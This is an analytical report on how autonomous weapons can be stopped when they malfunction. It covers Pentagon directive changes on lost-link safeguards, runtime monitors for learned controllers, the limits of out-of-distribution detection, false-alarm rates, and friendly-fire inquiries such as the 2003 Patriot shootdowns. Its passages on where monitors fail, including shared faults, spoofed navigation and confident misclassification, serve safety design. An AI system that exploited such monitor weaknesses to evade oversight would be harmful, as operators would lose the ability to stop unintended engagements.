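The Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 revision said that the core of the directive was unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), but the revision removed an explicit safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons aboard or integrated with uncrewed platforms. Under the 2012 text, if communications failed or degraded, such a weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

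In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed boat launches towards a coast a loitering munition, which is a small drone with a warhead that circles until it has something to attack. Its operator allows it 40 minutes inside a five-kilometre box. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link. What the drone does next depends on how its designers prepared for a lost link.

In the simplest case, the operator has already selected a particular missile launcher, and the munition loses its communications link but continues and attacks the launcher. Both versions of the policy allow this without a senior review because a person chose the target. Neither requires the munition to turn back just because it has lost the link. If a school bus parks beside the launcher after the link is lost, the operator may see it on another sensor but be unable to stop the attack.

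Suppose the launcher leaves the area set for the engagement and the munition can't reach its operator. The 2023 text requires the munition to end the engagement or obtain the operator's input, so it must break off. The 2012 text mentioned only time limits and required the weapon to "seek" input before continuing. Read very literally, that would have allowed a munition to continue after requesting instructions and receiving no reply, which the word "obtain" rules out.

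The link might instead fail before the operator has selected a target. The 2012 rule prohibited the munition from selecting one itself. The 2023 text has the same effect because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The munition would therefore have to circle, return or come down. Neither version specifies where it should land or whether its warhead must be safe when it does.

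A third design switches to an autonomous mode when the link fails and searches for launchers on its own. Under the 2012 text, this would have broken the lost-communications rule, so the design would have lost its exemption and needed both senior approvals. Under the 2023 text, it also loses the exemption and needs both approvals, because it has an autonomous mode. The officials could approve a weapon that broke the 2012 rule, so the rule was not an absolute ban. If they approved this design, either version would let it attack a target that no operator had picked.

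The revision changed little for weapons that are meant to become autonomous, though it did extend the same approvals to hand-launched munitions that have an autonomous mode, whether or not they count as part of an uncrewed platform. It weakened the safeguards against accidents more. The 2012 rule explicitly required designers to prevent a software fault from making a semi-autonomous munition pick a new target whenever its link dropped. The 2023 text gives them only a general duty to minimise failures, although its definition of failure mentions degraded communications. A programme would do well to keep the old sentence as a separate requirement.

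### The update that the White House ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains.) The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum gives no instructions on the senior reviews, the exemptions or lost links.

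No updated directive appears to have become public by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the operative one on the public record. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the revision, just as it approved the April targeting doctrine without disclosing it. But both earlier versions of the directive were public, so a secret replacement would break sharply with that practice.

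NSPM-11 also requires a review of the directive every year. CSIS calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although Pentagon rules already required a review every ten years. There is a good case for the faster pace, since Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. But if a weapon spends five years in development, the rules could change several times between its first senior review and its second. Its manager would need to record which requirements applied when the design was settled.

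The memorandum separately requires that all AI in national security be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and can correct it when necessary. This is closer to NATO's governability principle than to the Pentagon's, because switching a system off is only one form of correction. The definition also covers monitoring, which the Pentagon's principle leaves largely implicit. A manager who can show monitoring and a working means of deactivation should satisfy both the memorandum and the Pentagon's principle.

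### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The Defense Department's AI principles apply to AI in weapons for as long as the 2023 directive does. The directive requires systems to be consistent with the principles at both senior reviews, and it requires commanders to follow them in use. NSPM-11 doesn't name the principles. It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era document on AI, together with "associated guidance", but the principles are older than that memorandum and came from the Defense Department.

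The principles' position is weaker outside weapons. The Department's own memoranda of 2020 and 2021 apply them to software that plans supply routes, and no official statement from 2026 seems to confirm or withdraw those memoranda. Early that year, the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implies that the Department would reassess its earlier restraints. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to align their policies with it. The principles are therefore probably still in force, but a supplier that wants certainty about the off switch should have the requirement written into its contract.

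### Project Agincourt and the reviews

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The project's leaders aim to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo in which the leaders told staff to discuss new acquisition powers with Congress by the end of the year. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

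So far, none of this appears to have changed who must approve an autonomous weapon. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth asked the project in its founding memo to prototype an acquisition process built on rapid testing and fielding. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the leaders wrote in a 19 October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity.

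Under the directive, using a weapon in combat counts as fielding it, but using it in exercises doesn't, and using it in competitions held as tests shouldn't either. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt or has a waiver, the senior officials must approve it before its first combat trial, and good results in combat can't replace that approval.

Pressure for speed may affect counter-drone weapons sooner. Many of them engage only objects and work under an operator's supervision, so they can fall within the directive's exemptions, which leaves the ordinary safety and legal reviews as the main checks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo that shortens those reviews. Lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat another service's safety review of the same system for the same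 use unless a material change has created a new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the guidance in November.

Reusing a sound safety review saves time with little downside. But a stop mechanism that worked with one service's gun, crew and radio network may not work with another's. For these weapons, it will matter a good deal whether a different network counts as a material change.

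Project Agincourt's leaders also want each regional commander to build a different mix of systems, which could mean more work for the senior reviewers. Under the directive, commanders may not use a weapon in ways its approval doesn't cover. A drone approved for attacks on ships in the open Pacific might need two new reviews before it could hunt vehicles near European towns, where its operators would have more reason to call off an attack.

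## Defining and detecting unintended behaviour

A crew can stop unintended behaviour only if a person or device detects it. The Pentagon's AI principles don't define the term. The nearest official definitions are those of "failure" and "unintended engagement" in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09.

### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The causes it lists range from coding errors and operator mistakes to jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A weapon with no broken parts can therefore still fail if the enemy deceives it. Because the definition includes perceived failures, a crew that suspects its radar is misreading aircraft can treat the problem as a failure before anyone has proved a fault.

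The directive defines an unintended engagement as a weapon's use of force against people or things that its commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This does not mean "never engaging targets". A gun that never fired would not hit friendly aircraft but would leave the airfield undefended, so a stop that triggers too easily is also a defect. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

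Unintended behaviour includes more than unintended engagement. For example, an armed drone patrolling a border might pick up false satellite-navigation signals, fly over the neighbouring country for six minutes and return without firing. This is a failure but not an unintended engagement, because the drone used no force. The duty to minimise failures covers only unintended engagements, so a programme could satisfy it with a drone that strays but never fires, even though the neighbour might shoot the drone down or mistake the flight for an attack. Under the governable principle, straying alone is enough to require some means of disengaging or deactivating the drone.

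### Whose intent counts

Whether behaviour is unintended depends on whose intentions it is compared with. The definition of failure implies the designers' intentions, since it refers to what the system was designed to do. The definition of unintended engagement names commanders and operators, while the governable principle doesn't specify anyone. Four hypothetical cases show when the difference matters.

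In a plain malfunction, such as a memory fault that sends a drone to the wrong valley, the designer, commander and operator all agree that the behaviour was unintended.

When software correctly carries out a bad specification, its behaviour may still be unintended. Suppose engineers specify that any truck with a rotating radar is an air-defence vehicle, and a drone attacks a truck that carries a weather radar. The software would pass any test against that specification, but the engagement was unintended because the commander wanted to attack air defences. It was probably also a failure, because the definition of failure includes the phrase "intended or designed", and a system can work as designed without doing what people intended.

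Sometimes nobody has formed an intention about the behaviour. For example, one company's patrol drone might keep 500 metres away from other aircraft, while another company's drone follows any aircraft that moves away from it. Together they could drift across a border, even though each is working as programmed. If neither company considered the combination, only the commander who launched both drones could have had an intention about it, and that intention may have been vague. The directive requires testing to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but testers can try only some of the combinations that a commander might use.

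The hardest case is an attack that is lawful but escalatory. For example, during a limited naval conflict, a drone with permission to attack radars that guide missiles towards the fleet destroys one on the mainland of a nuclear-armed state. The radar was a lawful target of the permitted kind, so the drone did what the engineers, the operator and the commander had asked for, but their political leaders had wanted to keep the war away from the mainland. The attack was not a failure, and it was hardly an unintended engagement. Whether it was unintended behaviour depends on whether the political leaders' intent counts. The word "escalatory" would have suggested that it does, but the Pentagon dropped it.

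The commander's intent for the particular mission is probably the best standard for deciding when to stop a system, because the commander knows the situation, gives the orders, and can pass on what political leaders want. The designers' intent is more useful for testing before anyone has planned a mission. Software can't compare a drone's conduct with a commander's unstated wishes, so somebody has to turn those wishes into limits.

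### Turning intent into limits

The table gives six limits for an imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers.

| Limit | Example | What a monitor has to measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Stay inside a box five kilometres across | Position | An attack on the wrong vehicle inside the box |
| Time | No attack after 40 minutes | Elapsed time | A mistake in the first minute |
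| Target class | Missile launchers only | The label the software gives an object | An ambulance labelled as a launcher |
| Rate of fire | At most one attack every ten minutes | Weapon releases | The first wrong attack |
| Confidence threshold | No attack if the software's score is below 0.95 | The score | A confident mistake |
| Allowed state changes | No direct step from "return" to "fire" | The current state and the one requested | A wrong decision reached by permitted steps |

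The directive already defines two terms that apply to the last row. An "operating state" is a variable or set of variables that reflects the system's status, and a "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move from one state to another. Under the directive's testing rules, a new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require operational testing of the whole system. A designer could also use the matrix to limit the system during a mission, by marking some transitions as forbidden and blocking them.

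Target class is harder to define. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", but a general class, such as one model of tank, is not specific enough. Tan describes a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to hunt for them one by one, even inside a fixed area.

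A tank's presence in a given area doesn't by itself show that it is the one an operator selected, because tanks move. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it was seen 20 minutes earlier, a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. Any tank the swarm finds there may belong to another unit. After two minutes, the circle covers only about three square kilometres. A programme could therefore make an operator's selection expire after a few minutes unless the drones have kept the target in sight.

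### How a runtime monitor enforces the limits

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system's behaviour against fixed limits while the system runs. The usual arrangement is called Simplex. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a learned controller runs the system until the monitor finds that continuing would violate a safety condition. Control then passes to a simple, verified backup controller. The backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, even if it can't complete the mission.

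A monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit, because an aircraft can't turn on the spot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a way of doing this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. They expressed each limit as a margin h, such as the height above a minimum altitude, which becomes negative when the aircraft breaks the limit. The smallest margin is the one that counts. Their software repeatedly calculated what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

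safety margin = min { h_b(end of the turn), smallest h during the turn }

Here h_b is a separate measure that is zero or positive if the aircraft has completed the turn. While the result is positive, the aircraft still has a safe way out. As the result approached zero, the software gradually blended the turn commands into the pilot's, and it gave control back when the pilot flew away from the limit.

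The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024 with a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits in some of them. The aircraft always stayed inside its permitted area and above its altitude floor of 18,700 feet. It exceeded its limit of 4 g, the force of acceleration on the pilot, by fractions of a g because the real controls responded differently from the simplified model in the software. The system also made the aircraft bob up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and it sometimes intervened well before it needed to.

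These are good results for limits on area and altitude. But the monitor didn't supervise an AI pilot in these flights, and AI software might send commands that no human pilot would send. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the model of the aircraft is. None of the tests involved choosing a target, where a weapon's worst mistakes are likely to happen.

Research on self-driving cars has a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors mainly check for collisions, road boundaries and safe manoeuvres, and don't check whether a high-level command will take the car into a restricted region or leave it unable to finish its journey. Likewise, a drone can fly without fault towards an ambulance, and a monitor that checks only how it flies would not detect the problem.

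In the four cases, a monitor with an area limit would catch the drone in the wrong valley and the pair drifting over the border. It would stop the attack on the coastal radar only if someone had excluded the mainland from the permitted area. It would let the drone attack the weather radar, because the truck matches the specification.

A monitor can also share the fault it is supposed to detect. If a drone's monitor and navigation software use the same receiver, false satellite signals will give both the wrong position. Engineers of digital controls for nuclear plants worry about such shared faults, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering. Identical copies of a program contain the same errors, so the established defence is to use different designs. For a drone, that might mean a monitor with its own receiver, or one that estimates position from speed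 and heading.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Fixed limits do little about a drone that mistakes one object for another. Engineers therefore also try to detect inputs unlike the software's training data. The simplest method is the confidence threshold in the table, where the system rejects any object with a low score. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that such thresholds assume unknown objects will score low.

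Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a confidence score measures how certain the software is about which of its known labels fits best, not whether any of them fits. Software trained to recognise only cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. By the same reasoning, software trained to recognise only tanks and launchers could label a combine harvester a tank with high confidence.

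Li and colleagues tested common confidence-based methods on 14 image-recognition models. When the threshold was set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed on average. With a text model, over 90 per cent of unfamiliar sentence pairs passed.

The usual remedies helped only in part. Larger models improved slowly, and the largest still confused some unfamiliar images with familiar ones in a way that no method based on its internal features could correct. The researchers also trained a model to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "anything else" category, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice. Training a different model to be unsure about odd images made it more than 10 per cent less accurate on altered versions of things it knew, which would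 be a serious drawback in software that has to recognise a tank in snow.

A detector can also miss an object, leaving no score to compare with a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, counts both the unknown objects that the software misses and those it misclassifies as familiar ones. A school bus could be attacked because the software labels it as a launcher, or hit in a strike on a real launcher nearby because the software missed the bus.

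These experiments mostly used ordinary photographs, so the percentages won't carry over to military sensors, but the cause of the failures probably will, because it lies in what the software learned to distinguish. *GURU*, drawing on earlier experiments, concludes that uncertainty estimates are necessary but not enough, since they get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most.

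### Why most alarms may be false

Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if real problems were rare. Suppose one mission in 1,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of sound missions. In 100,000 missions, 100 go wrong and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. In general:

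share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of missions that go wrong, d is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of the other missions that it wrongly flags.

Catching every bad mission would barely change the result, which would still be about 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the monitor flagged only one sound mission in 1,000, about half its alarms would be real. With the detection rates that Li and colleagues found for images, however, fewer than 1 per cent would be. (They measured single images and not whole missions, so this is only a rough comparison.)

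The more often a monitor checks for unintended behaviour, the lower its false-alarm rate per check must be to keep the same rate per mission. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks in an hour-long mission. If the checks are independent, limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of missions requires a rate of about one false alarm per 360,000 checks.

Requiring two monitors to agree is one way to reduce false alarms. If each performs as in the example and their errors are independent, they will jointly flag 98 of the 100 bad missions and only about ten sound ones, so about 91 per cent of alarms will be real. However, they will miss two bad missions instead of one. Using two copies of the same software would add very little, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

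An operator who uses the single monitor and stops at every alarm will abandon about ten sound missions for each bad one. That makes sense only if a bad mission does more than ten times as much harm as abandoning a sound one. A bad mission easily could do that much harm when a missile may be heading for a hospital, but perhaps not when a supply drone is carrying blood to wounded soldiers.

Experience may make operators less willing still. Even if the monitor works exactly as described, there is a nearly 40 per cent chance that an operator's first ten alarms will all be false. It would be natural to start ignoring them, or to wait for more evidence until it is too late to stop. (Operators can also trust a machine too much, which is a separate problem.)

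One way to make false alarms more tolerable is to make the response to an alarm less disruptive. An operator who only has to hold fire for 20 seconds and check another sensor can tolerate many more false alarms than one who has to abandon the mission. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends something similar for spacecraft. Its "watchdogs" monitor the software's confidence, and its "guardrails" adjust what the software does near a limit instead of shutting it down. But an operator has no time to check another sensor if the missile is five seconds from impact.

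### How tight the definitions should be

Testers, monitors and accident investigators need a specific standard to compare a system's behaviour with, and the word "unintended" doesn't provide one. The Department seems to accept this, since its directive tells the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI principles. Tan also argues for clearer definitions, saying that ambiguity can undermine battlefield decisions and leave companies unsure what they have agreed to.

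The usual objection to limits set in advance is that war is unpredictable. An enemy launcher may drive 200 metres outside the area where a drone is allowed to attack and keep firing at friendly troops, and an enemy who learns that a drone gives up after 40 minutes can hide until it does. The United States made a related argument in 2016, when, according to Tan, its mission to the United Nations called the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 has commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. That advice is about approvals, but a drone that stops too readily also causes delay.

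This objection is strong against limits that engineers fix at the factory, but much weaker against limits that a commander sets for each mission. Designers can require every drone to have an area limit and a time limit but let the commander choose the values, so the commander can allow a larger area if launchers tend to move. Changing the limits during the mission requires a working link, however, so a jammed drone has to keep the ones it started with.

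Some intentions can't be expressed as numbers. "Avoid escalation" is a reasonable order to give a ship's captain, but a drone has no sensor that can measure escalation. The commander can exclude the mainland or ban attacks on certain kinds of radar, but won't think of everything. To cover the remaining cases, someone who understands the politics has to be watching and able to call off the attack, or the drone has to stay away from the coast.

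## Past attempts to stop malfunctioning weapons

Armed forces have long relied on crews to watch automatic weapons and call off mistaken attacks, and accident inquiries record how some of those crews failed. Most of the cases here involve air-defence weapons, which have been able to fire automatically since the 1980s. As far as the public accounts show, none of the weapons used machine learning. In some cases a part broke, and in others the equipment worked as designed but on bad information, which is also a failure under Directive 3000.09.

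### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing its crew of two. Patriot is a system of radars and surface-to-air missiles. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes how the battery's crew came to fire. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they queried the object electronically, got no identifying reply, and fired.

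The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. It met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad enough to cover the many kinds in the world. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft that can't identify itself. Coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which gave them a poorer picture of the airspace.

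The first two of the five steps in stopping a weapon failed. The crew never tried to call off the attack because they did not realise that it was wrong. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A short delay would probably have prevented the attack without an off switch. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have led to the crew's deaths.

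According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. The British board, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors, five of which concern how the Army had set up Patriot and how its crews used it. The British list is more useful to someone designing a way to stop a weapon, because transponders will sometimes fail and the weapon and its crew have to handle those failures.

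After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units added a safeguard that contributed to the next accident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes the safeguard. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator halts it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot. Commanders kept the automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look at a target before a missile was launched.

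Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only for the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile used its own seeker to find a target as it got close. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

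Standby deactivated only the launchers' ability to fire. The software went on classifying tracks and was set to act on them as soon as a launcher came off standby. The fifth step, reaching a safe state, had therefore failed before the false track appeared, because standby was safe only until somebody ended it. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The accident is a good argument for the directive's rule that an interface must show which actions the system takes on its own.

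Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18. He had argued against relying on the automatic mode since 1992, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his objection is hard to answer. An abort command helps only if someone knows the missile is heading for the wrong target, and this crew thought they were shooting at a ballistic missile. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

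After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order worked, and the batteries launched no more missiles in the campaign. But it also removed most of their value, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley remarks that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

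The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, explained why even a rare error was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot shot down two of them, or about one in every 20,000 sorties. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, targeted or hit a friendly aircraft. For the same reason, most of a monitor's alarms are false when real problems are rare.

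The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is less hopeful because he considers people very poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then intervening at short notice. He also argues that such a system is in effect fully automatic when its crew is badly trained. The Army began teaching operators to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script.

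### Guns that fire faster than a crew can react

On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Soldiers there probably had less than two seconds to react, compared with the minute the Patriot crew had to consider the Tornado.

The defence minister, Lekota (2007), gave the official sequence of events in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns, 20 metres apart, were firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which he described as normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second.

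An early newspaper report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), states that the gun spun through 360 degrees and fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. This is very different from the minister's account, in which nobody had time to try to stop the gun.

The more sober reports don't agree on the details either. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) puts the burst at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Hosken and colleagues give the rate of fire as 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second. At that rate, one barrel would take about two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds, and could fire only one or two in an eighth of a second. These figures can't all be right, but the reported bursts are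 all too short for a person to react. Emptying two 250-round magazines would take nearly half a minute, even with both barrels firing at that rate. The early report also blamed a "computer gremlin", which the later inquiry ruled out, so the short burst is more credible.

*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry led by retired major general Johan Jooste traced the accident to a mechanical failure on gun number 124. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The crew had set the gun to manual mode, in which soldiers aim it and clamp the barrel in position. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within preset boundaries. According to Engelbrecht, investigators also found that a pin had failed on a similar weapon in another country, and that the manufacturer had not reported this to South Africa.

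Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun appeared to have been missing its end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc. Young said they would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. He was sure there had been negligence, but the board and the police found none.

Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. The Mail & Guardian reported that a spokesman for the minister thought the whole report was unlikely to be released. A later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, she said in reply to a question in parliament that because the subject was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would brief her on it in person if she asked.

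Whether or not the end-stops were in place, they are the right kind of protection against such an accident because they work without anyone noticing a fault or making a decision. Like the launcher that shot down the F/A-18, this gun caused harm just after people had returned it to service. The soldiers at the other guns were still at their posts when the repaired gun fired again. Moving them out of its reach for the first few shots would have protected them from nearly any fault in the repair.

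In October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso was using its Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends a ship at close range, in an exercise about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or fragments from the gun hit the nearby USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring another sailor. In the usual account, the Phalanx had hit its target drone and then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea.

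The evidence for that account is thin. The U.S. Navy's *JAG Manual Investigations*, a list of inquiries that the service has released, has two entries for 1989, and neither concerns El Paso. If the account is correct, the gun had stopped the threat but could not detect that it was over. It is unclear how much time the crew had or what, if anything, they tried.

The gun's rate of fire gives some idea of the difficulty, however. Early versions of the Phalanx fired up to 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 for every second a sailor takes to react, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. In a 1996 exercise described in the article, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was supposed to fire its Phalanx at a target banner, but its crew had a US Navy A-6 Intruder in their sights instead and shot it down. Even if a crew cuts a burst short, the gun may already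 have fired dozens of rounds, so protection for friendly ships and aircraft has to be in place beforehand, for instance by blocking the gun from firing in their direction.

### A target drone that did not turn away

On 16 November 2013, a target drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off southern California. A control team at the Point Mugu naval base had flown the drone straight at the ship to test its missile defences. The team then ordered the drone to turn away, but it did not respond, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. The drone broke through the hull and started a fire. Two sailors suffered minor burns, and the damage cost $30 million.

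The ship had a second chance to stop the drone when its weapons system recommended firing on the approaching aircraft, but the crew ignored the recommendation and did not issue a "rogue drone" alert. The Navy's report named equipment malfunctions as the main cause. It also found that the control tower at Point Mugu was slow to react, and it recommended administrative action against the captain and three of his crew (Claims Journal, 2014).

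Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that virtually everyone in the exercise had thought a collision extremely unlikely and had concentrated on targeting and data. That belief undermined both layers of protection, the command to turn the drone away and the ship's guns and missiles. If each failed independently once in 100 attempts, to use invented figures, both would fail together only once in 10,000. But the failures are not independent when people are so certain the drone will turn that they are slow to shoot if it doesn't.

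The Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong, so telling crews to be more sceptical of automatic systems would have helped over Kuwait. The same advice might have made things worse on Chancellorsville, where the crew disregarded their system even though it was right. The sailors needed a rule agreed in advance, such as a distance at which they would fire unless the drone had already turned. They would then not have had to judge, in the last moments of an exercise, whether something they thought nearly impossible was happening.

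Shooting down a runaway machine, unlike sending it a command, can work even when the machine no longer responds. US forces shot down one of their own Reaper drones in 2009 after its operators lost the link. In August 1956, however, US fighters fired rockets at a runaway target drone, a converted Hellcat aircraft, over southern California and failed to bring it down. It later crashed in the desert. The method also requires an armed ship or aircraft within reach, and the wreckage may land on someone.

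Some weapons give people little chance to stop them when they malfunction. In 1982, a Harpoon anti-ship missile left a Danish frigate although nobody had activated the launch key. It flew 34 kilometres and exploded among empty holiday cottages. In another accident, a US Navy jet fired a practice missile at an old hulk, but the missile locked onto an Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek, and killed a crew member. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman* mentions no attempt to divert the missile.

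### The warnings during the USS Gettysburg shootdown

The most recent of the cases with a published inquiry was in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and the ships had spent several hours fighting off drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the investigation, reports that Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's Super Hornet jets between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. The first missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the second missed. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

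The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles, but the aircrews couldn't know this. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, one pilot assumed that the approaching missile was meant for a Houthi drone or cruise missile until it changed course towards his own aircraft.

Other people in the strike group recognised the mistake while it was happening. A legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had been treating as an enemy missile. Soon afterwards, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship could still fire while word of a possible friendly-fire incident was spreading through command channels.

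The investigation concluded that Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in his command centre could not help him regain it. One person had detected the problem, but the captain, who could decide to stop, had not. The weakness was in communication between the people who understood the mistake and the captain, whereas engineers who design a stop tend to think about the link from the operator to the weapon. The isolated Patriot battery in Kuwait had a similar weakness, since a better connection to its headquarters might have shown its crew that the object was friendly.

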